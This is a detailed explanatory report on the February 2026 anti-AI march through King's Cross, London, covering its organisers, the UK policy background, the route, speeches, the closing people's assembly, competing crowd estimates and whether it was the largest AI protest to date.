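# The anti-AI march through King's Cross, London, on 28 February 2026

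## Who organised the march, and what prompted it?

On Saturday 28 February 2026, a few hundred people marched through King's Cross, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, to protest against how companies and governments were developing and using artificial intelligence. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug did most of the organising. PauseAI UK campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and Pull the Plug, then only a few months old, campaigns about the harm that AI does now. Several smaller groups joined them, and the organisers called the march the largest protest yet specifically about AI.

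The organisers chose King's Cross because of the companies there. PauseAI's event page called it the area "where all the big tech companies are based". OpenAI's London office is on Pentonville Road, near King's Cross station, and Meta, Google and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind also have offices in the neighbourhood. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, gives a wider reason for campaigning in Britain: DeepMind has its headquarters in the country, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their second-largest offices there. All three companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

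### PauseAI and Pull the Plug

PauseAI began in 2023 as an international campaign for a pause in frontier AI development. Since February 2024 its legal entity has been a Dutch charitable foundation chaired by Joep Meindertsma. The foundation's goal, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information* page, is to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI", and its board members are unpaid. Maxime Fournes, chief executive of the international organisation, left the AI industry after twelve years because of the dangers he saw in it, according to *Pull the Plug*, a sympathetic report on the march by the independent news outlet Real Media. By the time of the march PauseAI was active in more than 14 countries.

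PauseAI UK was small. Miller is a doctoral student at Oxford with more than four years' experience in technical AI safety research, and he has organised for PauseAI since its first protest in May 2023. He largely ran the UK group alone until 2025, by which time its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Matilda da Rui then joined as deputy director, after three years of work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and more than ten years as an entrepreneur. Miller estimated, in reply to a reader, that about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and that perhaps another 100 people would fairly reliably turn up when prompted. A march of several hundred therefore had to attract many people who were not regular supporters.

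PauseAI UK was also short of money. Its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. The international organisation paid all of this until the middle of 2026, after which the UK branch had to raise its own funds. In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects, it reported that individual donors and members had given around £13,000 in two months. At its usual rate of spending, that would last a little under seven weeks.

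Frieda Lurken, who had helped to found the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025, according to *Scream if you want to move slower!* in the AI policy publication Transformer. They meant it to be a popular movement from the start. On its home page, Pull the Plug described its founders as a small bunch of people worried about their industries, their community and nature. They wrote that they were "no tech experts" and should not have to be to have a say.

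The group says it does not want to switch AI off, despite its name. It accepts that AI is useful for things like spell checks and DIY tips, but objects to a few technology billionaires making the decisions. In early 2026 it complained that employers were replacing workers with AI and that AI companies were copying artists' work without payment. It also worried about teenagers turning to chatbots for mental health support, and about the police, courts and army using AI.

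Pull the Plug proposes citizens' assemblies whose decisions would bind the government. A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Pull the Plug said it would organise its own assembly if ministers refused to pay for one.

Less is known about Pull the Plug's resources than about PauseAI's. Pull the Plug's sign-up page for a later march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, links to the crowdfunding site Chuffed for donations, but neither the sign-up page nor the home page gives income or membership figures.

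### The smaller groups

Accounts differ on which groups belonged to the coalition. In its press release on the day of the march, PauseAI (2026) listed three members: itself, Pull the Plug and Assemble. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer, left out Assemble and named Mad Youth Organise. Real Media mentioned both groups and listed Blaksox as a supporter.

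Assemble had the clearest role, which was to run a people's assembly in a Bloomsbury church hall after the march. Anyone can attend a people's assembly, which is held in small facilitated groups, whereas a citizens' assembly tries to bring together a representative sample of the public. Waging Nonviolence (2025), an online magazine about protest movements, reported that Roger Hallam and a few Just Stop Oil activists set up Assemble in March 2024 with seed money from the Climate Emergency Fund. Hallam had co-founded both Just Stop Oil, which campaigned against new oil and gas production, and Extinction Rebellion.

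Assemble has no policies of its own. Its founders want ordinary people to make decisions that elected politicians now make. In July 2025 it brought together 100 people, some drawn at random and some nominated by their communities, to turn the demands of local meetings into a national charter. It then offered to organise assemblies for Your Party, the new left-wing party of Jeremy Corbyn and Zarah Sultana, but the party declined in October. Bertie Coyle, another of Assemble's founders, told Waging Nonviolence that the group would work with any organisation that wanted its help. That made Pull the Plug, which appeared within months, a natural partner.

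Much of the march's method therefore came from British climate activism. Lurken and Hallam both helped found Extinction Rebellion, which has citizens' assemblies as one of its three standing demands. The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer wrote that the march's message was closely aligned with all three. PauseAI UK did not grow out of climate activism. Miller says a large share of its members had never campaigned for anything before, and considers this a strength because it makes the group more appealing to people who are not very political.

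Mad Youth Organise is a youth-led mental health campaign that the patient group Just Treatment coordinates. It mainly targets social media companies, and had already protested outside Meta's London headquarters in February 2025. Big Issue reported at the time that the campaign wanted a tax on big technology companies and other industries that it blames for young people's poor mental health. The magazine said the tax could raise £5.2 billion a year, enough to close the estimated gap in mental health care for young people. The campaign calls this a "misery tax" and proposes a rate of 4%, according to *Recap big tech and mental health with Mad Youth Organise*, published by the mental health network NSUN.

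Blaksox, which Real Media spelled "Black Sox", works for greater equity for Africa and the Global South. Its founders include Lee Jasper, who was a senior adviser to Ken Livingstone when Livingstone was mayor of London. Jasper's profile on the Community Organisers website describes Blaksox as a self-help social movement. It is not clear what Blaksox did for the march beyond supporting it.

### Two camps that had seldom marched together

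The coalition was unusual because the two groups at its centre, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, have different main concerns. Campaigners about AI have tended to fall into two camps. PauseAI belongs to the AI safety camp, whose campaigners and researchers worry mainly about losing control of advanced AI, with consequences as severe as human extinction. Pull the Plug belongs mostly to the AI ethics camp, which worries mainly about harm that AI already does, such as lost work, abuse, bias and surveillance.

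Miller calls the two "historically opposed". They have been at odds partly because each has seen the other as a competitor for attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other prominent critics of the industry replied that the letter focused on hypothetical future dangers and ignored people AI was already harming.

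Safety campaigners have the opposite worry. Miller writes that PauseAI UK often has large short-term incentives to water down its message, and that doing so would pull it away from the most severe risks. He is glad the group's name contains its main demand, because this makes it harder to drift. He also thinks a group focused on future AI can grow faster than one focused on existing harm, because each advance in AI brings it new recruits.

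The remedies also differ. A pause in frontier development would leave today's chatbots, image generators and police systems running. A citizens' assembly might decide against a pause after hearing the evidence.

The two groups' concerns overlapped, though. Pull the Plug cited on its home page Nobel prize winners who fear what would happen if AI went rogue after becoming part of essential infrastructure. Miller treats job losses and autonomous weapons as important in their own right, and also as a way of getting people to think about the risk of extinction. Both groups also agreed that the British government was doing too little.

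### UK policy in February 2026

Labour won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than a year and a half later, ministers had not introduced an AI bill and had put far more visible effort into growth. In January 2025 the government adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which included more public computing capacity and "AI growth zones", where data centre developers would get faster planning decisions and easier access to power. Real Media contrasted this support for rapid expansion with the slow progress on regulation. It also cited research from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, in which about nine in ten people wanted fairness, safety and social benefit to come before economic gains, speed of innovation or international competition.

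PauseAI complained in its press release that, despite the government's promises on AI safety, there had been "no new legislation, not even a consultation". This is a fair description of policy on frontier AI, but it is too broad for AI in general, because the government had consulted on AI and copyright in the winter of 2024–25.

Without a law, Britain relied largely on the companies' cooperation. The government's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, but developers decide whether to give it access before release. In 2025 the magazine TIME found that Google DeepMind had not given the institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before releasing it. PauseAI UK responded in August with an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments.

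PauseAI UK took the same complaint to Parliament. In December 2025 it helped arrange a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can raise a subject but cannot change the law. Miller believes three MPs drew on PauseAI's notes in their speeches. One of them was Shockat Adam, the independent MP for Leicester South. Assemble had run local assemblies with him during the 2024 election. There was no AI bill to amend, so PauseAI UK then tried to attach proposals to a bill on cyber security.

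The march followed months of lobbying that had won sympathy from some MPs but no legislation. PauseAI was also encouraged by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had recently said that he would support a pause if every other developer joined in. It used the march to press the heads of the other companies to say the same. By 5 February, 92 people had already signed up on PauseAI's event page, so the march was not a response to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that filled the headlines in the last week of the month.

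### How the organisers advertised it

The two main groups recruited separately, each with its own sign-up page and its own demand. Pull the Plug's cheerful *March Against The Machines* form promised free food and hot drinks, asked people to bring a placard and a friend, and described the event as the UK's first AI march, something to tell one's children about. PauseAI had been protesting in London since 2023, so that claim holds only if marches are counted separately from other protests. The form gave the starting point as OpenAI's office at 221 Pentonville Road, while PauseAI's page gave number 207.

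PauseAI's page listed Miller and da Rui as hosts. The group advertised the march as the first by a coalition of AI activist groups and predicted that it would be the largest protest so far to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. It promised speeches, testimony from people already affected by AI, and an assembly at the end. To make families feel able to come, it stressed that the march would be legal and nonviolent and that the organisers were in touch with the police. PauseAI got more sign-ups than Pull the Plug.

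PauseAI's page most likely first called the event "March Against the Machines", then changed to the less combative "AI Safety March" by 5 February, though the surviving copies do not settle the order. The "AI Safety March" copy shows 92 sign-ups, against 24 on the other, and sign-ups seldom fall by three quarters as an event approaches. It also has links to both groups' websites, which look like a later addition. However, the "March Against the Machines" copy has the later storage date, which suggests the opposite order.

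That order would fit the group's wider approach. Miller says PauseAI UK aims for a more measured tone than most campaign groups, and in his review of the year he lists the event as the "March for AI Safety". Pull the Plug kept the name "March Against The Machines" and used it again for its march on 5 December 2026.

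## What happened on the day, and how many people came?

People began gathering at noon outside York House, the building on Pentonville Road where OpenAI has its London office. The day was cold and windy. The organisers had set aside four hours for the event, according to Pull the Plug's sign-up form. The marchers walked from OpenAI to Meta, then to Google DeepMind and Google's own offices, stopping for speeches at each. They finished in a church hall in Bloomsbury, south of King's Cross.

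Several people who attended for different reasons wrote about the march. Transformer sent a reporter, and a supporter wrote as a volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK. Lloyd Evans (2026) mocked the whole event in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, published in The Spectator, a conservative weekly. Another writer, at their first protest, feared that superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work) would kill everyone, and was disappointed that most of the speeches were about something else. These accounts largely agree about the route but differ a good deal about the mood.

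### From OpenAI to King's Cross

The day opened with a rally on the pavement. Transformer names the host as Lydia, probably the young woman with a microphone whom Evans describes. She asked the crowd whether they could trust "the tech bros" with their data (no) and whether they needed regulation now (yes). She told them they were making history and promised a hot meal at the end. A few organisers then gave short speeches.

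PauseAI's volunteers handed out placards in the group's colours, orange and black. One read "If you can't steer, don't race", and another had a request for companies not to build human-level AI until experts agreed that it would not cause human extinction. Pull the Plug had its own placards, some with the group's name and some with just a picture of a sad-looking electrical socket. The first-time protester guessed that about half the placards were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's. These shares are a poor guide to how many people each group had brought, because the groups were giving the placards out.

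The rest were homemade, and some were much ruder. One showed a pig with the ChatGPT logo for its backside, and another swore at AI. A woman who makes picture books had spent six hours on a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer wrote that the placards "weren't anti-technology", which fits most of the printed ones but not all of the homemade ones.

The march then set off down the hill towards King's Cross station in the bus lane. Evans says that the marchers stepped into it deliberately and that a number 73 bus had to crawl along behind them. Near Euston Road they stopped three lanes of traffic. An ambulance with its siren on was stuck for a few minutes, and Evans complains that no one cared. Transformer also reported that the march briefly stopped traffic on a main road, but did not mention an ambulance.

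The organisers had been in touch with the police beforehand, but it is unclear whether the police had agreed to let the marchers use the road. Evans describes company security guards at two of the stops but mentions no police officers.

Transformer reported that someone on a bicycle at the back of the march was playing Daft Punk. Evans saw a cycle rickshaw carrying the loudspeakers, probably the same vehicle. The march turned north into York Way, where it spread across the northbound lane and held up more traffic. Diners in a burger restaurant near the station stopped eating to stare.

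### Chants

Most of the chants were call and response. On York Way the leader shouted "It's not too late" and the crowd was meant to answer "to regulate", but she had to explain this before it worked. Evans joined in, and remarked that the leader of an anti-robot march had turned the marchers into robots. Outside Meta, Lydia asked whether people trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children. The crowd shouted "no" each time.

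Between Meta and DeepMind, a student who Evans thought was about 19 started a blunter chant: "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die." Evans says the marchers joined in enthusiastically. Another marcher remembered starting a similar rhyme near the front, on the way to the assembly, and thought it had caught on a little. The first-time protester had wanted to hear more about extinction but recalled neither chant. People in different parts of a march can easily hear different things.

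One chant told chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement. The first-time protester was furious about it, and PauseAI UK's members later argued at length in their group chat about whether "techbro" was a useful word. One member thought the side against using it had won.

### Who spoke?

There were speeches at all four offices. The organisers spoke outside OpenAI, and most of the invited guests spoke later. Several accounts name speakers, but none gives a full list. The people they mention are:

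- **Irina Tavera**, PauseAI's organising director, spoke early in the day about autonomous weapons. She compared AI with nuclear weapons and argued that countries can choose to cooperate.
- **Rachael Kent**, a senior lecturer in digital economy at King's College London, talked about the power of large technology companies and hardly mentioned AI. She had won a £1.5 billion case against Apple on behalf of 36 million App Store customers, as Real Media reported.
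- **An unnamed student**, the same one who later started the chant about everyone dying, spoke outside Meta about flying weapons that can kill without a human decision.
- **Maxime Fournes**, chief executive of PauseAI's international organisation, spoke outside DeepMind. He told the marchers that they disagreed about plenty of things but had all concluded that AI should slow down.
- **Tom Stoneham**, a professor of philosophy at the University of York, talked about how much electricity new data centres will need.
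- **Clara Maguire**, executive director of the campaign group The Citizens, and **Clare Norburn**, a playwright and producer, also spoke, according to Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026).

The last two names are the least certain because they come from Intelligibberish, a weak source that does not cite where it got them. It calls Kent a competition law researcher, and describes Harry Atkinson as a filmmaker at the march without mentioning that he co-founded Pull the Plug. It also does not report what Maguire or Norburn talked about.

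It is also unclear exactly who spoke where. Transformer reports that Fournes spoke outside DeepMind, and Evans heard an "energy guru", almost certainly Stoneham, there too. But the first-time protester remembered only one speech at DeepMind, followed by two at Google, so Stoneham may have spoken at Google instead. A marcher who loves birdwatching recalled, with some annoyance, that a speaker outside Google praised an AI app that identifies birds from their song.

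The speeches got a mixed reception. Evans says Kent was so boring that everyone around him started chatting. Transformer treated the same speech as a sign of wider anger at big technology companies. When Stoneham mentioned fossil fuels and nuclear power, the crowd booed and whistled. The first-time protester liked Fournes's speech but thought most of the others were poor, and felt that general complaints about big companies had drowned out the warnings about extinction.

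The blog post *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* makes the opposite complaint about the same speeches. It says there was too much "doomer" talk of superhuman AI, which made the technology sound more impressive than it is.

### Who was watching?

The march was on a Saturday, so the offices were closed. The blogger thought it "a bit daft" to march past empty buildings, but conceded that it might give people who already agreed a sense of belonging. A weekday march would have reached more of the companies' staff, but fewer people could have taken time off to join.

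Six security guards in red uniforms lined up across the entrance to Meta while their boss made phone calls and took photographs. Guards at DeepMind told the marchers to move back from the door, although Evans says they were in a public area. One made Evans move about six inches, which he found so petty that he took it as proof that no robot could replace a human being. None of the accounts mentions violence or arrests.

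The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer was walking near the stewards at the front when a man in his thirties came over to ask what the march was for. He was a lawyer who used AI every day to draft documents, and he was worried about his job. A few other people cut through the line of marchers, and one joked that they were not counter-protesters and were just trying to cross, but the joke fell flat.

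The crowd was varied. Transformer's reporter talked to a musician, a group of three picture-book authors and illustrators, and a graduate in computational intelligence who did not want to "promote the extinction of humanity". The people the reporter asked had not been following Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the reporter had expected everyone to be talking about. This suggests the organisers reached people who do not normally keep up with AI policy.

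Writers described the mood very differently. The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer called it slow and thoughtful, "a collective intake of breath". Evans thought the marchers were miserable and most of them could not wait to die. The first-time protester quite enjoyed walking with a crowd in which many people seemed to share the same fear. Transformer's account is the most useful, because its reporter interviewed people along the way and had less of a point to prove. It describes a noisy, good-humoured march whose members had very different worries.

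### How did the assembly work?

The march ended at St George the Martyr Church on Queen Square, where the organisers served hot drinks and vegan food. Assemble then ran its people's assembly. Evans mentions plates of steamed rice but does not describe the assembly.

People sat in small groups at about a dozen tables, each with a facilitator. They discussed what worried them about AI and what they thought should be done about it. Each group then picked one person to summarise its discussion for the whole room. Some of these speakers noticed that nobody was signalling to them to stop, and kept talking. At the end, one person summarised what all the groups had reported.

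The first-time protester described one table where three of the six people were worried mainly about extinction and three mainly about other things. Their summary put extinction first, followed by a long list of other concerns. The same thing happened in the final summary for the whole room. Anyone who heard only the final summary would know that extinction had come up, but not that it was the main worry of half the people at that table.

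One weakness of the method is that a summary of summaries can record which subjects people raised, but not how many people raised them or how strongly they felt. A show of hands or a written vote would have shown this. The method also favours ideas that nobody objects to. One table reported that its members could all agree that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp.

In its press release, PauseAI described the assembly as a "citizens' assembly-style gathering" to discuss what responsible AI development should look like. It only loosely resembled a citizens' assembly, because the people in the church hall were not chosen by lot and most of them had just been on a march against AI companies. The accounts of the assembly also do not mention any expert evidence.

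One marcher who had to leave early thought it rather silly to hold an assembly of protesters. Someone else replied that it could still be worthwhile. People remember more of what they have discussed than of what they have only heard in a speech. They also get to know each other, which makes them more likely to come back, and trying out an assembly may win support for official ones. These are good reasons for a campaign group to hold such a meeting, but its conclusions aren't a guide to what the public thinks.

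It is not clear what happened to the results. Real Media reported that the participants had developed a strategy for action and for building the movement, which Pull the Plug would promote over the following months. The first-time protester vaguely thought the summary would go to some level of government.

### How many people came?

Estimates of attendance run from 100 to "thousands". Much of the difference comes from people counting at different times, with some counting the rally, some the march and some everyone who took part during the day.

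Will Douglas Heaven, who covered the march for MIT Technology Review, wrote of "a couple of hundred" protesters. The first-time protester's best guess was 300, with an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500. This is the only estimate with a margin of error. *for concern of biocultural regionalists* (Salleh, 2026), posted to an environmental mailing list a month after the march, contains a short text that gives another figure and is headed "XR UK", the usual abbreviation for Extinction Rebellion UK.

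| Source | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evans, a hostile eyewitness | 100 | The opening rally |
| Heaven, a reporter | A couple of hundred | The march |
| Real Media, a sympathetic news outlet | Around a couple of hundred | People who went to the companies' offices |
| *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, by a critical attendee | A few hundred | People who came out for the march |
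| Text posted by Salleh | Nearly 300 | People who gathered outside OpenAI |
| Transformer | 300 | The peak |
| The first-time protester | 300 (probably 200 to 500) | People who showed up |
| Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, in *One year of PauseAI UK* | Around 300 | The march |
| PauseAI, in its press release | More than 300 | The march |
| Intelligibberish | Up to 500 | The march |
| Pull the Plug, as Transformer reported | 500 | The whole day, including the assembly |
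| The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer | Thousands | The march |

None of these sources quotes a police figure.

You can estimate the size of a crowd that stands still fairly easily by multiplying the area it covers by the rough number of people per square metre, but this doesn't work well for a march. A march bunches up when it stops and stretches out when it moves, people join and leave along the way, and nobody at street level can see all of it at once.

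The usual solution is to stand in one place and count people as they go past. One person could have done this easily for a march this small. If 300 people walked five abreast at one metre per second, with two metres between rows, their 60 rows would form a line about 120 metres long and take two minutes to pass. But none of the people who gave a figure said that they had counted this way, and the figures are all round numbers, which suggests that they were estimates.

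The same sums show that "thousands" must be wrong. If 2,000 people walked in the same way, they would form a line 800 metres long and take more than 13 minutes to pass a junction. Transformer reported only a brief hold-up, and Evans, who wanted to make the disruption sound bad, said the ambulance waited for just a few minutes. The volunteer was near the front for at least part of the march, with most of the crowd behind, and may have misjudged its size. If the text that Salleh posted did come from Extinction Rebellion UK, someone else in the same organisation thought there were fewer than 300 people.

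Evans's figure of 100 is too low for the march as a whole, but it could be right for the moment he counted. People often turn up late to a rally, and he does not say how many were marching by the time he reached Meta. According to the text Salleh posted, nearly 300 people were at the same spot, which is plausible if the crowd grew before it set off. Evans was also writing for an issue dated seven weeks after the march, and a small crowd suited his article.

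Quite a few estimates remain, ranging from 200 to a little over 300, but they are not all independent. Two come from PauseAI, which had an interest in a large turnout, and Transformer does not say who made its estimate. The first-time protester was a friend of Matilda da Rui, PauseAI UK's deputy director, and showed her the article before publishing it, although it was hardly flattering about the march. The two news reports that simply describe the size of the march, by Heaven and Real Media, both say a couple of hundred. Real Media supported the march, so it had no obvious reason to play down the numbers.

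Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is harder to judge because it measures something else. Peak attendance is the largest number of people present at one time. An all-day total also includes everyone who left before the peak or arrived after it, so it is always at least as large. If 100 people leave after the first speech and another 100 arrive for the second, the total rises by 100 but the peak stays the same.

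For both 300 and 500 to be right, 200 people must have taken part but missed the busiest moment. The assembly could account for only some of them. A dozen tables of six would hold about 70 people, which fits Real Media's report that "dozens" took part, and many of those had surely also been on the march. Even if none of them had, another 130 people would have had to come and go during the rally and the march. This is possible, but no one who was there describes so much coming and going. Pull the Plug may also have added the numbers at the march and the assembly together, counting some people twice. How it arrived at 500 is unknown, so it is safest to treat the figure as an upper limit.

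Intelligibberish lost this distinction altogether. It reported that up to 500 people had marched, and its headline dropped the "up to".

The evidence best supports a peak of 200 to 350 people, probably about 300. The total for the day must have been somewhat higher, but it is unlikely to have been more than 500.

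## Was it the largest protest against AI up to then?

About 300 people marched, a turnout Transformer called tiny compared with other recent protests in London. It could still have been the largest protest against AI up to then, depending on which protests you count. People had been protesting specifically about AI for only about three years, and most of the earlier protests had drawn a few dozen people at best.

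### How the organisers worded the claim

The organisers and their supporters claimed different records. PauseAI called the march the largest ever "AI safety protest" in the headline of its press release and the largest "focused specifically on AI" in the text. In his review of the year, Miller repeated the wording of PauseAI's event page, the largest protest "focused exclusively on the risks of AI", but near the top he shortened this to the largest AI protest in the world. The volunteer who wrote for Extinction Rebellion UK called the march the biggest ever protest about the use of AI, in the same sentence as the mistaken figure of "thousands". Transformer claimed only that it was the biggest AI protest in the UK.

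"AI safety" is the narrowest of these subjects, because it usually refers to the danger of losing control of advanced AI. "The risks of AI" also covers lost jobs, copied voices and pirated books. "The largest AI protest in the world" could include any protest where AI was even one of the issues.

The answer also depends on how protests are counted. PauseAI has often held protests in several countries on the same day, and these could count as one large protest or many small ones.

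A reasonable definition of the record is the highest peak attendance in one place at a protest whose main grievance was AI, whether a campaign group or a trade union organised it. Protests at which AI was one of several main issues don't count.

### Protests about advanced AI before the march

The first protests were tiny. Valentine Jones's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* describes how Miller and a fellow campaigner, Alistair Stewart, set up a table and a banner outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in 2023 and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. They had planned to protest there on Friday 19 and Monday 22 May, and to spend the weekend in between protesting at a conference for effective altruists in Wapping. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and often worry about AI. Miller and Stewart wanted a worldwide ban on developing systems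 more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

They hoped for up to 30 people. In *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Loubser calls the pair's early effort in the area a "two-man protest", though more people may have come on some days.

On 24 May 2023, a few hecklers turned up at University College London, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was giving a talk. PauseAI includes this in its list of protests but marks it as not an official PauseAI protest. The list has 14 entries from May to November 2023, six of them in London and others in cities including San Francisco, Brussels, New York and Melbourne. A later copy of the list adds a protest outside OpenAI in San Francisco in February 2024. Neither copy gives attendance figures.

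Some of these protests had narrower aims than a pause. On 29 September 2023, the campaigner Holly Elmore led one at Meta against the company publishing its model weights (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model.

The first protest that PauseAI advertised as the largest AI safety protest to date took place on 21 October 2023, in seven places across six countries. On 1 November PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park, where the British government was hosting the first international summit on AI safety. It organised protests in 13 countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024. It describes its protests for the Paris summit in February 2025 as larger still, with protesters in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joining in.

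There were protests abroad, but the London crowd was small. In Parliament Square that February, Valentine Jones counted around 20 people asking for a treaty to pause AI.

PauseAI's next London protest, on 30 June 2025, was bigger, and PauseAI (2025) called it the group's biggest yet. Protesters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind, accusing Google of breaking promises it had made in Seoul about testing its models and being open about the results. Google DeepMind told Loubser that it was committed to developing AI safely and was continuing to improve its testing and reporting.

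Estimates of the turnout run from a few dozen to about 75. Many of the marchers were probably visitors, because PauseAI held its first conference in London around the same time, with about 60 volunteers from several countries. Loubser interviewed a protester who had flown in from Philadelphia.

PauseAI's headline is right if protests in different places are counted separately. The march was at least four times the size of the June protest. Even if only half the marchers had come because of PauseAI, they would have outnumbered the crowd at June's mock trial.

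The answer is less clear if you add up all the protests held on the same day. PauseAI has not published a total for May 2024, but 20 to 25 protesters in each of 13 countries would make 260 to 325, so the international protests may have involved as many people as the London march. PauseAI also combined same-day protests when it announced its record in October 2023.

### The actors' picket in Burbank

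The strongest rival to the London march was a picket of Warner Bros. Studios in Burbank, near Los Angeles, on 1 August 2024. More than 300 video game performers and other actors took part, according to ABC News' *Video game performers protest unregulated AI use at Warner Bros. Studios*. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had gone on strike the week before, after more than 18 months of talks with the big games companies.

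The dispute was mainly about AI. A games company can record an actor's voice or movements and use AI to generate new performances from the recording, so the union wanted companies to get the actor's consent and pay for each such use. The companies said they had offered both, along with a large pay rise. The union objected that the offer did not protect everyone, because the companies treated some movement performers' work as mere "data". Fox 11 Los Angeles' *SAG-AFTRA video game actors strike over AI concerns* put the number on strike at roughly 2,600 and also named AI as the main sticking point. The union picketed Warner Bros. Games again on 28 August, this time with hundreds of actors, according to Audacy's *Video game actors picket outside Warner Bros. Games for AI protections* (2024).

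ABC News and PauseAI both wrote "more than 300", and both figures are estimates. They don't show which crowd was larger, and the two may well have been about the same size, so PauseAI had no good basis for calling its march the largest protest focused specifically on AI.

PauseAI could reply that a picket is a different kind of event, but its wording doesn't exclude unions. The two events did differ, in that the actors were bargaining with their employers, whereas most of the marchers didn't work for OpenAI or Google and wanted rules that would apply to everyone. It would also be hard to exclude the picket on the grounds that wages were part of the negotiations, since some of the speeches in London weren't about AI either.

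### Was it the largest in Britain?

The claim that the march was Britain's largest protest against AI up to then is much safer. The closest in size took place outside one of the same offices on 3 April 2025, when writers marched to Meta's building in King's Cross, chanting "Meta, Meta, book thieves". The Star's *Authors hold London protest against Meta for 'stealing' work to train AI* (2025) put the number at around 100, and LoveReading, a website for book buyers, put it at over 150.

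The writers were angry that Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books and research papers. The novelists Kate Mosse and Tracy Chevalier were among those demanding answers. The writers' protest was specifically about AI and was larger than PauseAI's "biggest protest yet" three months later, but the February 2026 march had about twice as many people as the higher estimate for the writers' protest.

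The table lists the main protests specifically about AI up to the march. It leaves out some smaller ones and some with no useful attendance estimate, such as a 2025 demonstration by voice actors in Mexico City against AI voice cloning. Nobody keeps a complete register of such protests, so any world record is only a record among those that English-speaking campaigners and journalists know about.

| Date | Place | Organiser | Main demand | Turnout |
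|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind and a conference, London | PauseAI | A ban on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Perhaps as few as two |
| 24 May 2023 | Sam Altman's talk, University College London | Not officially PauseAI | A halt to the race to build human-level AI | A few hecklers |
| 29 September 2023 | Meta, San Francisco | Holly Elmore | An end to publishing model weights | Unknown |
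| 21 October 2023 | Seven places in six countries | PauseAI | A pause on dangerous AI development | Total unknown; under 50 in London |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | PauseAI | A pause | Under 50 |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI and No AGI | An end to work on human-level AI | Unknown |
| May 2024 | 13 countries | PauseAI | A pause, before the Seoul summit | Total unknown; under 50 in London |
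| 1 August 2024 | Warner Bros. Studios, Burbank | SAG-AFTRA | Consent and pay for AI copies of performers | More than 300 |
| 28 August 2024 | Warner Bros. Games, Burbank | SAG-AFTRA | The same | Hundreds |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square, London, and other countries | PauseAI | A treaty to pause AI | About 20 in London |
| 3 April 2025 | Meta, London | Society of Authors | Answers about the use of pirated books | 100 to 150 or more |
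| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | That Google keep its safety promises | A few dozen to 75 |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Support from company heads for a pause in principle; citizens' assemblies | About 300 at the peak |

Miller has also said that London has had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023. This is true of PauseAI's own protests, but not if the pickets in Burbank count as AI protests.

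### Hollywood and the data centres

The claim that this was the largest AI protest in the world is the broadest and the easiest to challenge. Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023, partly to limit how studios could use AI to write scripts. On 21 June they marched through Los Angeles with members of other unions. The writers' union counted more than 5,000 people (WGA, *Solidarity by the Thousands*, 2023), while Fortune (2023) reported about 1,000. Even the lower figure is more than three times the size of the London march.

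AI was not the main subject, though. Fortune described the march as a call for a contract with payment guarantees and job security, and did not list AI among its aims. Adam Conover, a member of the union's negotiating committee, told the crowd that they were fighting for "a sustainable job in the face of corporate greed". The march is a weak candidate for the largest protest specifically about AI, but it would count if AI only had to be one of the issues.

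To match the London march, people who came because of AI would have had to make up 30% of the crowd by the lower estimate, or 6% by the higher one. Nobody surveyed the marchers, so there is no way to know whether they did. Counting only these people would also shrink the London figure, since some marchers there were mainly worried about the power of technology companies in general.

A rally of animation workers in Burbank on 10 August 2024 comes closer. They filled a car park two days before their union began contract talks with the studios. Written By's *WGAW Members Stand Union Strong with TAG* puts the crowd at more than 2,000, while Cartoon Brew's *Huge Turnout For Animation Solidarity Rally Ahead Of AMPTP Negotiations* says it looked well over 1,000. The union's president had called AI an "existential threat" to the industry, but Cartoon Brew's *Stand with Animation Rally* lists mass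 layoffs and outsourcing alongside AI as the main issues in the talks.

Whether the animators' rally counts as a larger protest against AI than the march is therefore a matter of judgement. If AI was the main reason for the animators' anger, their rally holds the record by a wide margin. But layoffs and outsourcing would have been good reasons to rally even without AI, and it is more natural to describe the event as a protest about jobs.

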